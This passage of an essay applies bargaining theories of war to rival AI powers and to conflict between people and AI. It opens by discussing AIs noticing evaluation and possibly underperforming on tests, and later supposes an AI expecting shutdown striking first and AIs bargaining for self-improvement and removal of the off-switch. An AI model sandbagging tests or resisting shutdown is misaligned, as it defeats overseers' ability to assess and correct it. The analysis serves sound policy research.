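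Inspection could resolve some of this uncertainty, but AIs increasingly notice when they are being inspected. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening. In Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how this changes the model's behaviour. An AI can perform below its ability on a test but not above it, so a test can prove that an AI is strong more easily than it can prove that the AI has no hidden abilities. Tests are even weaker evidence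 of how an AI would treat its rival after the inspectors left.

Some kinds of strength also disappear when an actor demonstrates them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced, jointly with OpenAI, that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and will not publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Both are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the middle of 2027, a move they had expected to take several more years.

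If A had found such a weakness and could read B's military messages, A would be more likely to win, and B would concede more if it knew. A could prove that it could read them most convincingly by handing over the attack itself. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that an attack of that kind is easy to check, because anyone given the code can see that it recovers the keys. A could reveal less by decoding a message that B had chosen, but B would still learn that its codes were broken and would replace them. So A has reason to keep quiet and make a demand that B thinks is a bluff. Conditional disclosure would help only if B could commit to keep using codes it knew A could read, or if the box could report acceptable terms without leading B to suspect why they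 favoured A.

### When the truth makes things worse

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* that a well-informed AI can leave a defender worse off even when it wants to help and everything it discloses is true. In one of their games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and none. An attacker that can't tell which defender it faces does best with a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2 either way. The outcome changes if an AI knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the AI says so, the attacker doesn't attack, and the defender gets 3. But the attacker then knows that silence means weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves the weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from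 2 to −3.5.

This is unraveling again, with the opposite effect on peace. The attacker's average payoff rises from 1.5 to 2.5, but the two sides' combined payoff falls from 3.5 to −1. The AI would do better to promise in advance never to say anything, but it can't make that promise believable, because whenever the defender is strong it will want to say so.

Private advice can backfire in the same way. In another of the games, the defender can guess a hidden fact or decline to. Without help, it declines and gets a payoff of 3. If an AI secretly tells it the answer, guessing becomes worthwhile, but the attacker expects this and changes its plan, so the defender gets only 2.

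Mattsson and colleagues show that such games exist, not that they are common. The parties in these games also cannot make a deal. If the weak defender could pay the attacker 3 not to attack, it would end up with 0 instead of −10. The defender's average payoff would then be 1.5, still below the 2 it got when nobody knew the truth. So openness between AI powers could reduce the number of wars while leaving weaker parties worse off, and those parties would have good reason to resist it.

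### The uncertain years before AGI

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether faster progress would reduce this kind of uncertainty. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. They can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in private code and data centres. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's strength and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a fast and fairly open race would shorten the dangerous period. AGI could then help rivals foresee the effects of a blockade or sanctions and misread each other less often.

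Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the speed itself is the danger. Companies in a hurry cut corners. They once held some models back for many months before release, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks. Automated forces could also escalate a clash before any human understood it. A government that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first.

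Kreps's argument depends on openness lasting through the AI race, because it assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Brundage also expects outsiders to be able to estimate computing power roughly, but says they still wouldn't know who really controls the chips, what the chips are running, or how efficient the secret training methods are. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival doesn't may put itself at a disadvantage.

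Kreps also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which looks too long now that unreleased models are finding flaws in the internet's cryptography. A shorter wait would mean fewer years of uncertainty, but any evidence that rivals exchanged would also go out of date sooner, because a rival may have a much stronger model a few months after an inspection.

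## Power shifts and preventive war

Even if inspection worked perfectly and each side knew everything about the other's strength, both now and for years ahead, they could still go to war. If one side is about to become much stronger, the other can foresee that it will demand better terms once it can insist on them. The weakening side may then start a war while it still has a good chance of winning, which is called a preventive war.

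In 1995, Fearon explained preventive war as a commitment problem. The declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack today. The rising side would promise to stay generous, because that would spare it a war it would probably lose, but nothing would make it keep its word once it is strong.

### Why no offer is large enough

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, where "tomorrow" might be ten years away. If they fight today, the winner takes both prizes and each side loses 0.2. If they wait and fight tomorrow, only tomorrow's prize is at stake and each side loses 0.1. The declining side would have a 0.8 chance of winning a war today, but only a 0.2 chance of winning one tomorrow.

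The declining side expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 from fighting today. To prevent that, the rising side can give up at most all of today's prize, which is worth 1. Tomorrow the rising side will concede only as much as the declining side then expects from a war, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth 1.1 to the declining side, so it attacks. Even if the declining side got 0.3 tomorrow, the most the rising side would concede to avoid a war, its total would be only 1.3.

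Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the declining side 0.75 of the prize in each period. The declining side would get 1.5 in total instead of the 1.4 it expects from war, and the rising side would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But in the second period the rising side can demand 0.9 and get it. Both sides know this in advance, so the deal fails unless something can enforce it. Some people hope AIs will be able to bind themselves to such deals through code that the other side can read.

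Decline alone isn't enough to cause a war. If the declining side's chance of winning today is 0.6 instead of 0.8, fighting is worth 1.0 and peace is worth 1.1, so it accepts the offer. With these numbers, it attacks only if its chance today is above 0.65. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, analyzes a version in which war costs the same whenever it happens. If both sides care about tomorrow as much as today, war follows only when the rising side's chance of winning more than doubles, which can't happen if that chance is already even. If tomorrow matters only half as much as today, the chance must more than triple, so patient actors are more prone to preventive war than impatient ones.

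Learning more about a rival can bring such a war closer. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that theories built on private information give a strange account of 1939, because they imply that Britain would have satisfied Hitler if it had known what he wanted. Britain made repeated concessions while it was unsure of his aims, and resolved to fight as it became surer. A few days before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's wish to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". These theories also have trouble explaining long civil wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew each other's strength well.

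### How fast is too fast

Powell's general result is that war comes from large, rapid shifts in power. A slower decline allows a deal. If the declining side's chance of winning falls only from 0.8 to 0.6, it can get 1 today and 0.5 tomorrow, for a total of 1.5, which is more than the 1.4 it expects from war.

A longer future makes even this slower decline dangerous, because the victor keeps every later prize. Suppose there are three periods, each with a prize worth 1. The declining side's chances of winning a war are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and war still costs each side a tenth of what is at stake. War today is then worth 2.1 to the declining side, compared with 2.0 for peace.

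Economic growth has a similar effect. Suppose AI makes tomorrow's prize three times as large as today's, and the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2, a drop that did not cause war in the earlier example. War today is now worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 = 2.0. Peace is worth 1 today and 0.3 tomorrow, or 1.3 in total, so the declining side attacks, and would do so even if its chance of winning today were only 43 percent. The rising side has little to offer today compared with what it stands to gain, and it can't hand over wealth that doesn't exist yet. It could borrow or sign over future income, but then its rival must again trust it to pay.

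AI might cause shifts of this kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a leading model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and has grown quickly since.

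These tasks are mostly software work, so METR's measure doesn't show how quickly anyone's chance of winning a war is changing. A design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions before it becomes a weapon. The measure also tracks the best models anywhere, while a power shift depends on the gap between rivals. If both sides improve at the same speed and neither can turn a small lead into weapons, rapid progress doesn't change either side's odds of winning.

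### Striking first and staying armed

A pre-emptive attacker thinks the enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first, while a preventive attacker fears being weaker years from now. International law may permit a pre-emptive war but rarely a purely preventive one, as the political scientist Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

Powell showed that both kinds of attack have the same cause. Suppose two equally strong sides dispute a prize worth 1, war costs each of them 0.1, and whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.7. Striking first is then worth 0.6 to either side. No division gives both sides that much, so at least one always has reason to attack. A side that chooses to bargain lets its rival strike first, which immediately cuts its own chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.3. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) likewise describe this as equivalent to a large,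 rapid power shift. With these costs, no division can satisfy both sides once the first striker's chance of winning exceeds 0.6.

Secret cyberattacks could create an advantage like this. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. They see the same danger between people and a powerful AI. People might fear that the AI will gain an advantage over them, the AI might expect them to shut it down, and each could have reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

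Two sides may also be tempted to fight when their relative strength never changes, because peace requires them to keep paying for weapons and a victor might be able to stop. Suppose two equal sides compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and each loses 0.2 by fighting. War is then worth 0.8 to each side. Peace with an equal split is worth only 0.7 if each must spend 0.15 per period on arms. Powell treats this as a separate mechanism from shifting power, and it bears directly on an AI arms race that shows no sign of ending. The two sides could save the money by disarming together, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm.

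### Bargains that change the odds

A concession can also shift power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia's fate at Munich in 1938 and the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel took from Syria in 1967. Whoever holds such territory is stronger in the next dispute, so giving it up invites further demands.

In Fearon's 1996 model, the side making demands keeps each one small enough that its rival would rather grant it than fight, and power changes hands slowly without a war. Powell again traces the cases where bargaining breaks down to large, rapid shifts in power. Chadefaux adds that bargaining can fail if one side cares more about the future than the other. A government that faces an election in two years would care much less about the future than an AI that plans for centuries.

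Goldstein's *Will AI and humanity go to war* raises two cases of this kind. In the first, AIs might ask for the right to improve themselves. Granting it may do people little harm at first, but if the improvement cuts their chance of winning a later conflict from 0.8 to 0.2, they face the same choice as the declining side in the two-period example. The second case is the off-switch. People would lose much of their power over the AI by giving it up, but the AI is never safe from them while they keep it. Fearon's 1996 result suggests making such concessions in small steps, for instance by allowing limited improvements and then reviewing them, but this works only if the improvements come in small steps.

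Chadefaux thinks that most models of war leave out an obvious remedy, that the rising side can give up some of its future strength. He proves that if two sides can bargain over power as well as the prize, no shift in power leads to war, however large or sudden it would have been. In the two-period example, the rising side could limit its weapons so that its rival's chance of winning a war tomorrow is 0.6 instead of 0.2, and peace would then be worth 1.5 to the rival. States have made bargains like this. The United States and the Soviet Union banned their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and India and Pakistan pulled troops back from their border in 2002.

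Such bargains can still require too large a sacrifice, which Chadefaux attributes to third parties, domestic politics and resources that serve several purposes. The last problem is extreme for AI. Scrapping a missile does not make a country poorer, but giving up the chips that train military AI would also hurt its businesses. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are so entangled that checking compliance would expose both military and economic secrets.

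### How often declining powers attack

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started out as a preventive war". Even if he was right, his claim doesn't show how often a power shift leads to war, because it leaves out the declining powers that never attacked. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a fight. The United States also did not use its early monopoly on atomic bombs to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

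The First World War is the most disputed case. One common explanation is that Germany's rise alarmed its neighbours. The historian Niall Ferguson instead describes Germany as the declining side, whose leaders thought they were losing the arms race and chose to "gamble on war before they fell too far behind". Both explanations fit the theory, but a theory that fits equally well whether Germany was rising or declining is hard to prove wrong. Other accounts stress German ambition, or blunders during July 1914, and don't require a power shift. There was also fear of a first strike. On 30 July the French prime minister ordered troops back ten kilometres along the whole German border, but this did not prevent war.

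Shifts big enough to cause such wars may be unusual. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". But their past rarity is weak evidence about the future, because advanced AI might make such shifts common.

New weapons programmes offer closer parallels. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither target could answer with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could, but in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the United States still ran a real risk of nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Chadefaux seems justified in counting the crisis as a success for bargaining over power, because the two governments settled it by negotiating over the missiles. Rendall and colleagues also seem justified in citing it as evidence that a nuclear power may risk catastrophe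 to avoid falling behind.

### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for the United States racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But if both assumptions hold, rivals have a strong reason to attack before the United States builds it.

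Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to turn this danger into a source of stability. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because both would perish. Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?* sets out the two motives they attribute to rivals. A state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and a state that keeps control could threaten everyone else's survival.

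*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that such threats are not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A deterrent threat also needs an agreed red line to be clear, but AI capability rises gradually, with no obvious threshold at which to attack.

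The most systematic study of the question is by two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They consider four variables, and each corresponds to something in the two-period example:

- how the balance of power is expected to shift, which is the fall from 0.8 to 0.2;
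- how well a preventive attack would work, which is the 0.8;
- what the attack would cost, which is the 0.2;
- whether leaders think a conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands once it is stronger, which is the expectation that it will ask for 0.9.

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One reason may be that a declining side attacks only if it would do well in a war today. The only state with AGI may be in that position, and its advantage will fade as others catch up. A state that has fallen behind has more to fear from the future but less chance of winning now. But it might only need to cripple a training run rather than win a war. Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the means available. These are far cheaper than an invasion and easier to deny.

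Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also begin with reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think that would change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an explosive rate. An AI race could also raise the risk of war by worsening an existing dispute. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status already divides the two countries.

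### Nuclear weapons and what leaders believe

Fearon returned to the subject in 2025, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argued that AGI is unlikely to change the basic fact of the nuclear age, that each major power can destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army. To escape this vulnerability, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence. Both require thousands of things to go right at once, and nobody can test either in advance. Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligent AI could reliably estimate the probability of success.

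The threatened state would also respond, even without AGI of its own. It could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its launch plans at random so that no AI could predict them. If AI made the oceans transparent, it could put missile submarines in a large lake inside its territory. If missile defence became very effective, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, as criminals smuggle drugs.

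Nuclear weapons change the two-period example in two ways. First, they make war far more destructive. In the example, the declining side stops wanting to fight once the damage it would suffer is 0.6 instead of 0.2, and a nuclear exchange would do much more damage than that. Second, the declining side has less to fear from the future, because growing richer doesn't let its rival conquer it. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny fraction of its economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

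Fearon still sees some dangers. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the stronger one, but the bidding can end in nuclear war. AGI could also help a state seize minor territory, and steps to protect nuclear forces against AGI could create new risks. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can foresee the limits of what AGI could do, and mention a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

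Mueller, in the same collection, focuses on what leaders expect AGI to do rather than what it can do. The first strike that Brundage fears, by a state that thinks its nuclear weapons are about to be neutralised, could happen even if that state was wrong. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report a similar pattern in a series of RAND exercises about a sudden AGI breakthrough. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to get it a lasting edge recommended a more aggressive response that would mean bypassing normal US government procedures.

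Doubt about whether power will shift can therefore keep the peace. In the two-period example, suppose the declining side isn't sure that its chance of winning will fall. Waiting is worth 1.7 if the chance stays at 0.8 and 1.1 if it falls to 0.2. The declining side attacks only if it thinks the fall is more likely than not. This gives some support to a worry that Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, draws from the RAND work, that telling leaders the truth about very powerful AI might make them more willing to attack. But keeping them ignorant isn't safe either, since they might then be surprised in the middle of a crisis.

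It isn't clear what China's leaders believe. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American AI closely, partly because American security is too weak to keep the technical work secret. But it notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Mueller adds that China may be content to let the United States build superintelligence first and then copy the results, in which case attacking American laboratories would be self-defeating.

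If beliefs matter most, a state can reduce the danger by making an attack look pointless. The RAND study recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that no single strike could stop a programme. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. Mueller warns that protection is expensive, that it may slow the work it protects, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains undefended. Threats of retaliation may be cheaper, but they work badly against untraceable sabotage.

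### Can a rising power promise restraint?

A rising power could also try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States might convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They stress that reassuring them would serve American interests, since a preventive war would be terrible for the United States even if it won.

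The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. How a government behaves while rivals can still punish it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they can't. Its intentions may also change, because new people take office or because great power changes the people who hold it.

Patell and Guest sort the signals a state could send by when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later behaviour. Spending money now to show goodwill proves little. An aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would spend the money too and wait. Agreeing to pay fixed costs later fails for the same reason. A public promise is a better signal, because breaking it would damage the government's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a country that dominates the world may not need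 a good reputation.

Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the rising state loses if it breaks its word. In the two-period example, the rising state could hand over all of today's prize and promise 0.4 of tomorrow's, which gives its rival the 1.4 it expects from war. Tomorrow the rising state would gain 0.3 by demanding 0.9 instead of keeping the agreed 0.6, so a deposit worth more than 0.3 would lead it to keep its word. They suggest placing AI chips in a country outside American control, where the United States could use them remotely but the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

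It is hard to make the deposit large enough. If AI multiplies a country's wealth, an amount that looks enormous today may be trivial by the time the country is tempted to attack. A country with overwhelming military power might also seize its deposit back, although it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival.

A foreclosure guarantee, as Patell and Guest call it, would remove the option of aggression altogether. A state might build only AIs that can't design devastating weapons, or that refuse to help use them against other countries. Nobody yet knows how to make AIs refuse reliably. Rivals would have to inspect the known systems and confirm that there were no secret ones, perhaps by tracking most of the country's computing power. An AI that couldn't design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons, and it could help build a successor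 without the restriction. A guarantee that passed from each AI to the next would be even harder to build, and it might lock in a mistake that people later wanted to correct.

The United States could take more modest steps now, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AIs should behave, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. A bill proposed in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress on combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour, so a law with that wording might not cover it.

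Patell and Guest don't think these steps would reassure a rival that was certain it would soon be at America's mercy and that America would exploit this. They expect real rivals to be less sure of both, in which case partial reassurance can be enough. Suppose the declining side gets all of today's prize and thinks the rising side might honour a promise of 0.75 tomorrow. It would choose peace if it thought the chance of that was at least 47 percent.

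## Stakes that cannot be divided

In the examples so far, two sides could split the prize in any proportion. Some stakes, such as a throne, are indivisible, meaning that the parties can't share them without losing most of their value.

In the running example, a settlement has to give A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. If the prize cannot be divided, A can get only 0 or 1. Neither side would accept 0, because A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. Even a coarse division might be enough to avoid war, since A could take two thirds if the sides could cut the prize into thirds. A more destructive war would also allow a settlement if B's losses from fighting exceeded 0.4, because B would then give up the whole prize. Indivisibility therefore prevents a settlement only when there are few ways to settle and both sides still expect something from war.

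### Payments, turns and lotteries

Fearon accepted that an indivisible stake could in principle lead rational states into war, but he thought private information and commitment problems were more convincing explanations. States usually have several disputes at once, so a side that gives way on one can get its way on another or accept money instead. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, though the two countries went to war that year. In the running example, A could take the whole prize and pay B something worth between 0.3 and 0.5.

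The sides could also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Suppose A and B draw lots for the prize, with a 60 percent chance for A. A expects 0.6 from the draw and 0.5 from war, while B expects 0.4 from the draw and 0.3 from war. Powell proves that this holds in general. War over an indivisible stake is a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides do better with a lottery that has the same odds and destroys nothing. This is true even for the risk-lovers described earlier, for whom no fixed division was better than war.

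Fearon thought that domestic politics usually explains why states don't use these devices. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over who would take the Spanish throne. Rival candidates could in theory have reigned in alternate years, but this would have broken so many conventions that no country would have accepted it. Nationalism has also made it harder to trade provinces than it was in the seventeenth century.

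### The loser of a fair draw

A lottery, like the ten-sided die in the 2017 discussion, helps only if the loser accepts the result. In the running example, whichever side lost would still expect a positive payoff from war (0.5 for A, 0.3 for B), so it would attack. Powell compares this with a contract dispute in which both parties may prefer binding arbitration to an expensive trial, but arbitration is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway. Powell concludes that an indivisible stake is a commitment problem, which leaves two rational explanations for war instead of Fearon's three.

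Some of these devices need much more trust than others. If A pays B at the moment it takes the territory, each side ends up with at least what it expected from war, so neither has a reason to go back on the deal. Taking turns requires the holder to step down each time, even though it may have used its turn to grow stronger. Drawing lots leaves the loser with nothing, so the result can hold without enforcement only if war would be even worse for the loser. If war did 0.7 of damage to each side, A would expect −0.1 from attacking after losing the draw and would do better to accept the result. Nuclear powers could therefore draw lots for an island more safely than states with cheap robot armies could.

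The events of 1870 partly support Powell. The family of the Prussian-backed candidate withdrew his claim to the throne on 12 July, which settled that issue in France's favour. The quarrel was then about a promise, because France demanded that the Prussian king never support the claim again, and he refused to agree. Bismarck, his chief minister, offended the French by publishing a shortened account of the exchange, and France declared war a week after the withdrawal. Historians still disagree about how much Bismarck wanted the war, and if he did want it, a better promise might not have prevented it.

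### How a stake becomes indivisible

Powell discusses three scholars who think indivisible stakes matter more than Fearon allowed. Ron Hassner argues that people often see sacred places as impossible to divide, and that disputed territory seems more indivisible the longer the dispute lasts. Stacie Goddard argues that whether a stake seems indivisible depends on how the two sides justify their claims while they bargain. A leader who calls a city the birthplace of the nation, for example, will have trouble accepting money for it later. Monica Toft attributes ethnic violence to the indivisibility of territory.

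Powell answers that such work may explain why states bargain harder over some things, but not why they fight, because a draw would still be better than a war. The logic is sound, but he assumes that leaders lose nothing by agreeing to a draw. If A's leader would lose support worth 0.2 by gambling with a holy city, the draw is worth only 0.4 to that leader, while war is worth 0.5.

A stake can also become divisible again. Jackson and Morelli point out that the parties to the Thirty Years' War wanted territory and autonomy as well as religious victory. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war in 1648 after thirty years of fighting, separated some of the religious disputes from the territorial ones. Catholics and Protestants lived together in some territories, and religious leaders lost authority over people in other territories. The parties could compromise on these arrangements more easily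 than on which faith was true.

### What AI powers might refuse to share

States want to be first to build superintelligence because of the wealth and security they expect it to bring, and they could share those benefits through a joint project or guaranteed access to the system, even though being first looks like an indivisible stake. Rendall and colleagues say that at most one party could win such a race, and they quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The importance of being first is partly a matter of belief. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any lead short-lived, in which case coming second would be only a small disadvantage.

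If the lead did bring a decisive strategic advantage, rivals could divide the benefits only if the agreement were enforced, because otherwise nobody could punish the winner for keeping everything. Drawing lots for the right to go first would also fail unless each side could check that the loser had stopped work. Goddard's argument suggests that public talk of a race makes such agreements harder, because a government that has justified its spending by saying there can be only one winner will struggle to defend a joint project. Governments may still be able to avoid this, since Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence.

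Whether rivals can share control over the values that shape the future depends on what those values require. Two groups that each want to live by their own rules can divide territory. An AI that wants as much of something as possible can accept half. Even if a single AI were going to shape the future, its developers could bargain over its mix of goals, provided each party could check the result. The stake is indivisible when a party insists that one moral code or religion govern everybody, because it would regard a world only half governed by it as a failure. Jackson and Morelli note that if a leader's aim is to eradicate another religion, there may be no acceptable agreement even with perfect enforcement.

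Space resources are the easiest of these stakes to divide. Rivals could split the solar system by mass or by energy, or each take different stars. Such a deal would be hard to enforce, because whoever arrived first could take more than its share and use the extra to grow stronger. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, but it sets no limit on how much anyone may use.

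### Would vast wealth make sharing rational?

Even if a stake is divisible, each side may want all of it. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could weaken this motive by making everyone much richer. He imagines two parties that each hold half of a total of 1. If the total grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of it, the other falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and has good reason to fight. If the total grows a thousandfold, the party left with a tenth has 100, which is 200 times what it had.

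Drexler measures the value of wealth by its logarithm, so each doubling adds the same amount of value. Suppose each side holds 1 and AI will increase the total to 1,000,000. With base-10 logarithms, an even split is worth 5.7 to each side and taking everything is worth 6. If defeat leaves the loser with its original 1, defeat is worth 0. A gamble with win probability p is worth 6p, which is better than sharing only if p is above about 95 percent.

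Two equally strong sides would each expect a value of 3 from war, the same as from 1,000 held for certain, so each would accept a thousandth of the new wealth rather than fight. The division could still be very unequal, because a side with a 98 percent chance of winning expects 5.88 from war and could hold out for about three quarters of the total.

This protection disappears if value rises in proportion to wealth, so that the millionth unit matters as much as the first. Sharing is then worth 500,000 and winning is worth 1,000,000, so a side gambles on war whenever its chance of winning is above 50 percent, the same threshold as without growth. If war destroyed a tenth of the wealth, the threshold would rise only to 56 percent. An AI that wanted to run as many copies of itself as possible would have preferences like this, and so would a person who thought every additional future life mattered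 equally.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that most people are so averse to risk that, as they get richer, they will pay a growing share of their wealth to avoid catastrophic losses. That supports Drexler's view for people, and perhaps for governments that answer to them, but it is little evidence about an AI whose attitude to risk comes from its training.

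The result also depends on defeat being ruinous, because a side is more tempted to attack an enemy that would be merciful in victory. If the victor would leave the loser a tenth of the new wealth, defeat is worth 5 instead of 0, and a side would gamble with a 75 percent chance of winning.

In a 2024 essay also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler adds that decision-makers must see the expansion coming and treat it as a single step. Suppose they look only one doubling ahead. Each side holds 1, and the total is about to grow from 2 to 4. To each side, sharing is worth 0.3, winning everything is worth 0.6, and defeat is worth 0. Either side would gamble if its chance of winning were above 50 percent, even though nineteen such doublings would bring the total to about a million. So future wealth might not protect a government from war if it plans only a few years ahead.

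A deal to share must also last. Suppose a broken deal would leave a party with 1, the same as defeat. If that party is as strong as its rival and expects 3 from fighting now, it would share only if it thought the deal had at least a 53 percent chance of holding. Drexler responds that states could build defences strong enough that a richer neighbour would not threaten them. In the 2024 essay, he asserts that such defences are possible and calls for more research on them.

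### Goods that growth leaves scarce

*The Mirage of Abundance*, a forthcoming article by the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, argues that AI won't bring social harmony by creating abundance, because scarcity will remain, and so will conflicts of interest and the incentives they create to misuse AI. The argument builds on the economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional goods". *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) interprets Hirsch's term as meaning scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. Examples are land in the centre of a capital city and the most senior post in a government, since factories can't make more of either.

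*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) reaches a similar result with an economic model that also uses logarithmic utility. In the model, AI makes one good very cheap to produce while the supply of another stays fixed. People can then consume a great deal of the cheap good, but access to the fixed one depends on who has the most wealth. Allocating the fixed good by some method other than money changes who gets it but doesn't make it less scarce.

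Rival powers also want things that growth can't multiply. There is only one Taiwan and one Jerusalem, and only one state can be the most powerful. Drexler argues that the rich could stay richer than everyone else while even the poorest lived very well, which would make differences in status somewhat less painful. But he concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

How much this weakens Drexler's case depends on how much the parties care about such goods. Suppose that, in the million-unit example, winning also brings a positional good worth 6, as much as all the new wealth. If the sides share the wealth and hold a fair draw for the positional good, each expects 5.7 + 3 = 8.7, compared with 12 for victory. A gamble then becomes worthwhile at about a 72 percent chance of winning, down from 95 percent. If the positional good were worth 20, the threshold would fall to about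 60 percent. The peaceful option also depends on the loser of the draw accepting the result.

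## Binding promises between AI actors

The declining power in the two-period example would stay at peace for 0.75 of the prize in each period, but it can't count on getting that share in the second. Two countries could draw lots for a holy city, but the loser has no reason to accept the result. Both deals fail because no one can enforce them, and AIs may have ways to bind themselves that states lack. An AI could let a rival read its source code, and could make its promises depend on what the rival's code will do. Two AIs could also build a third whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

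### Programs that read one another

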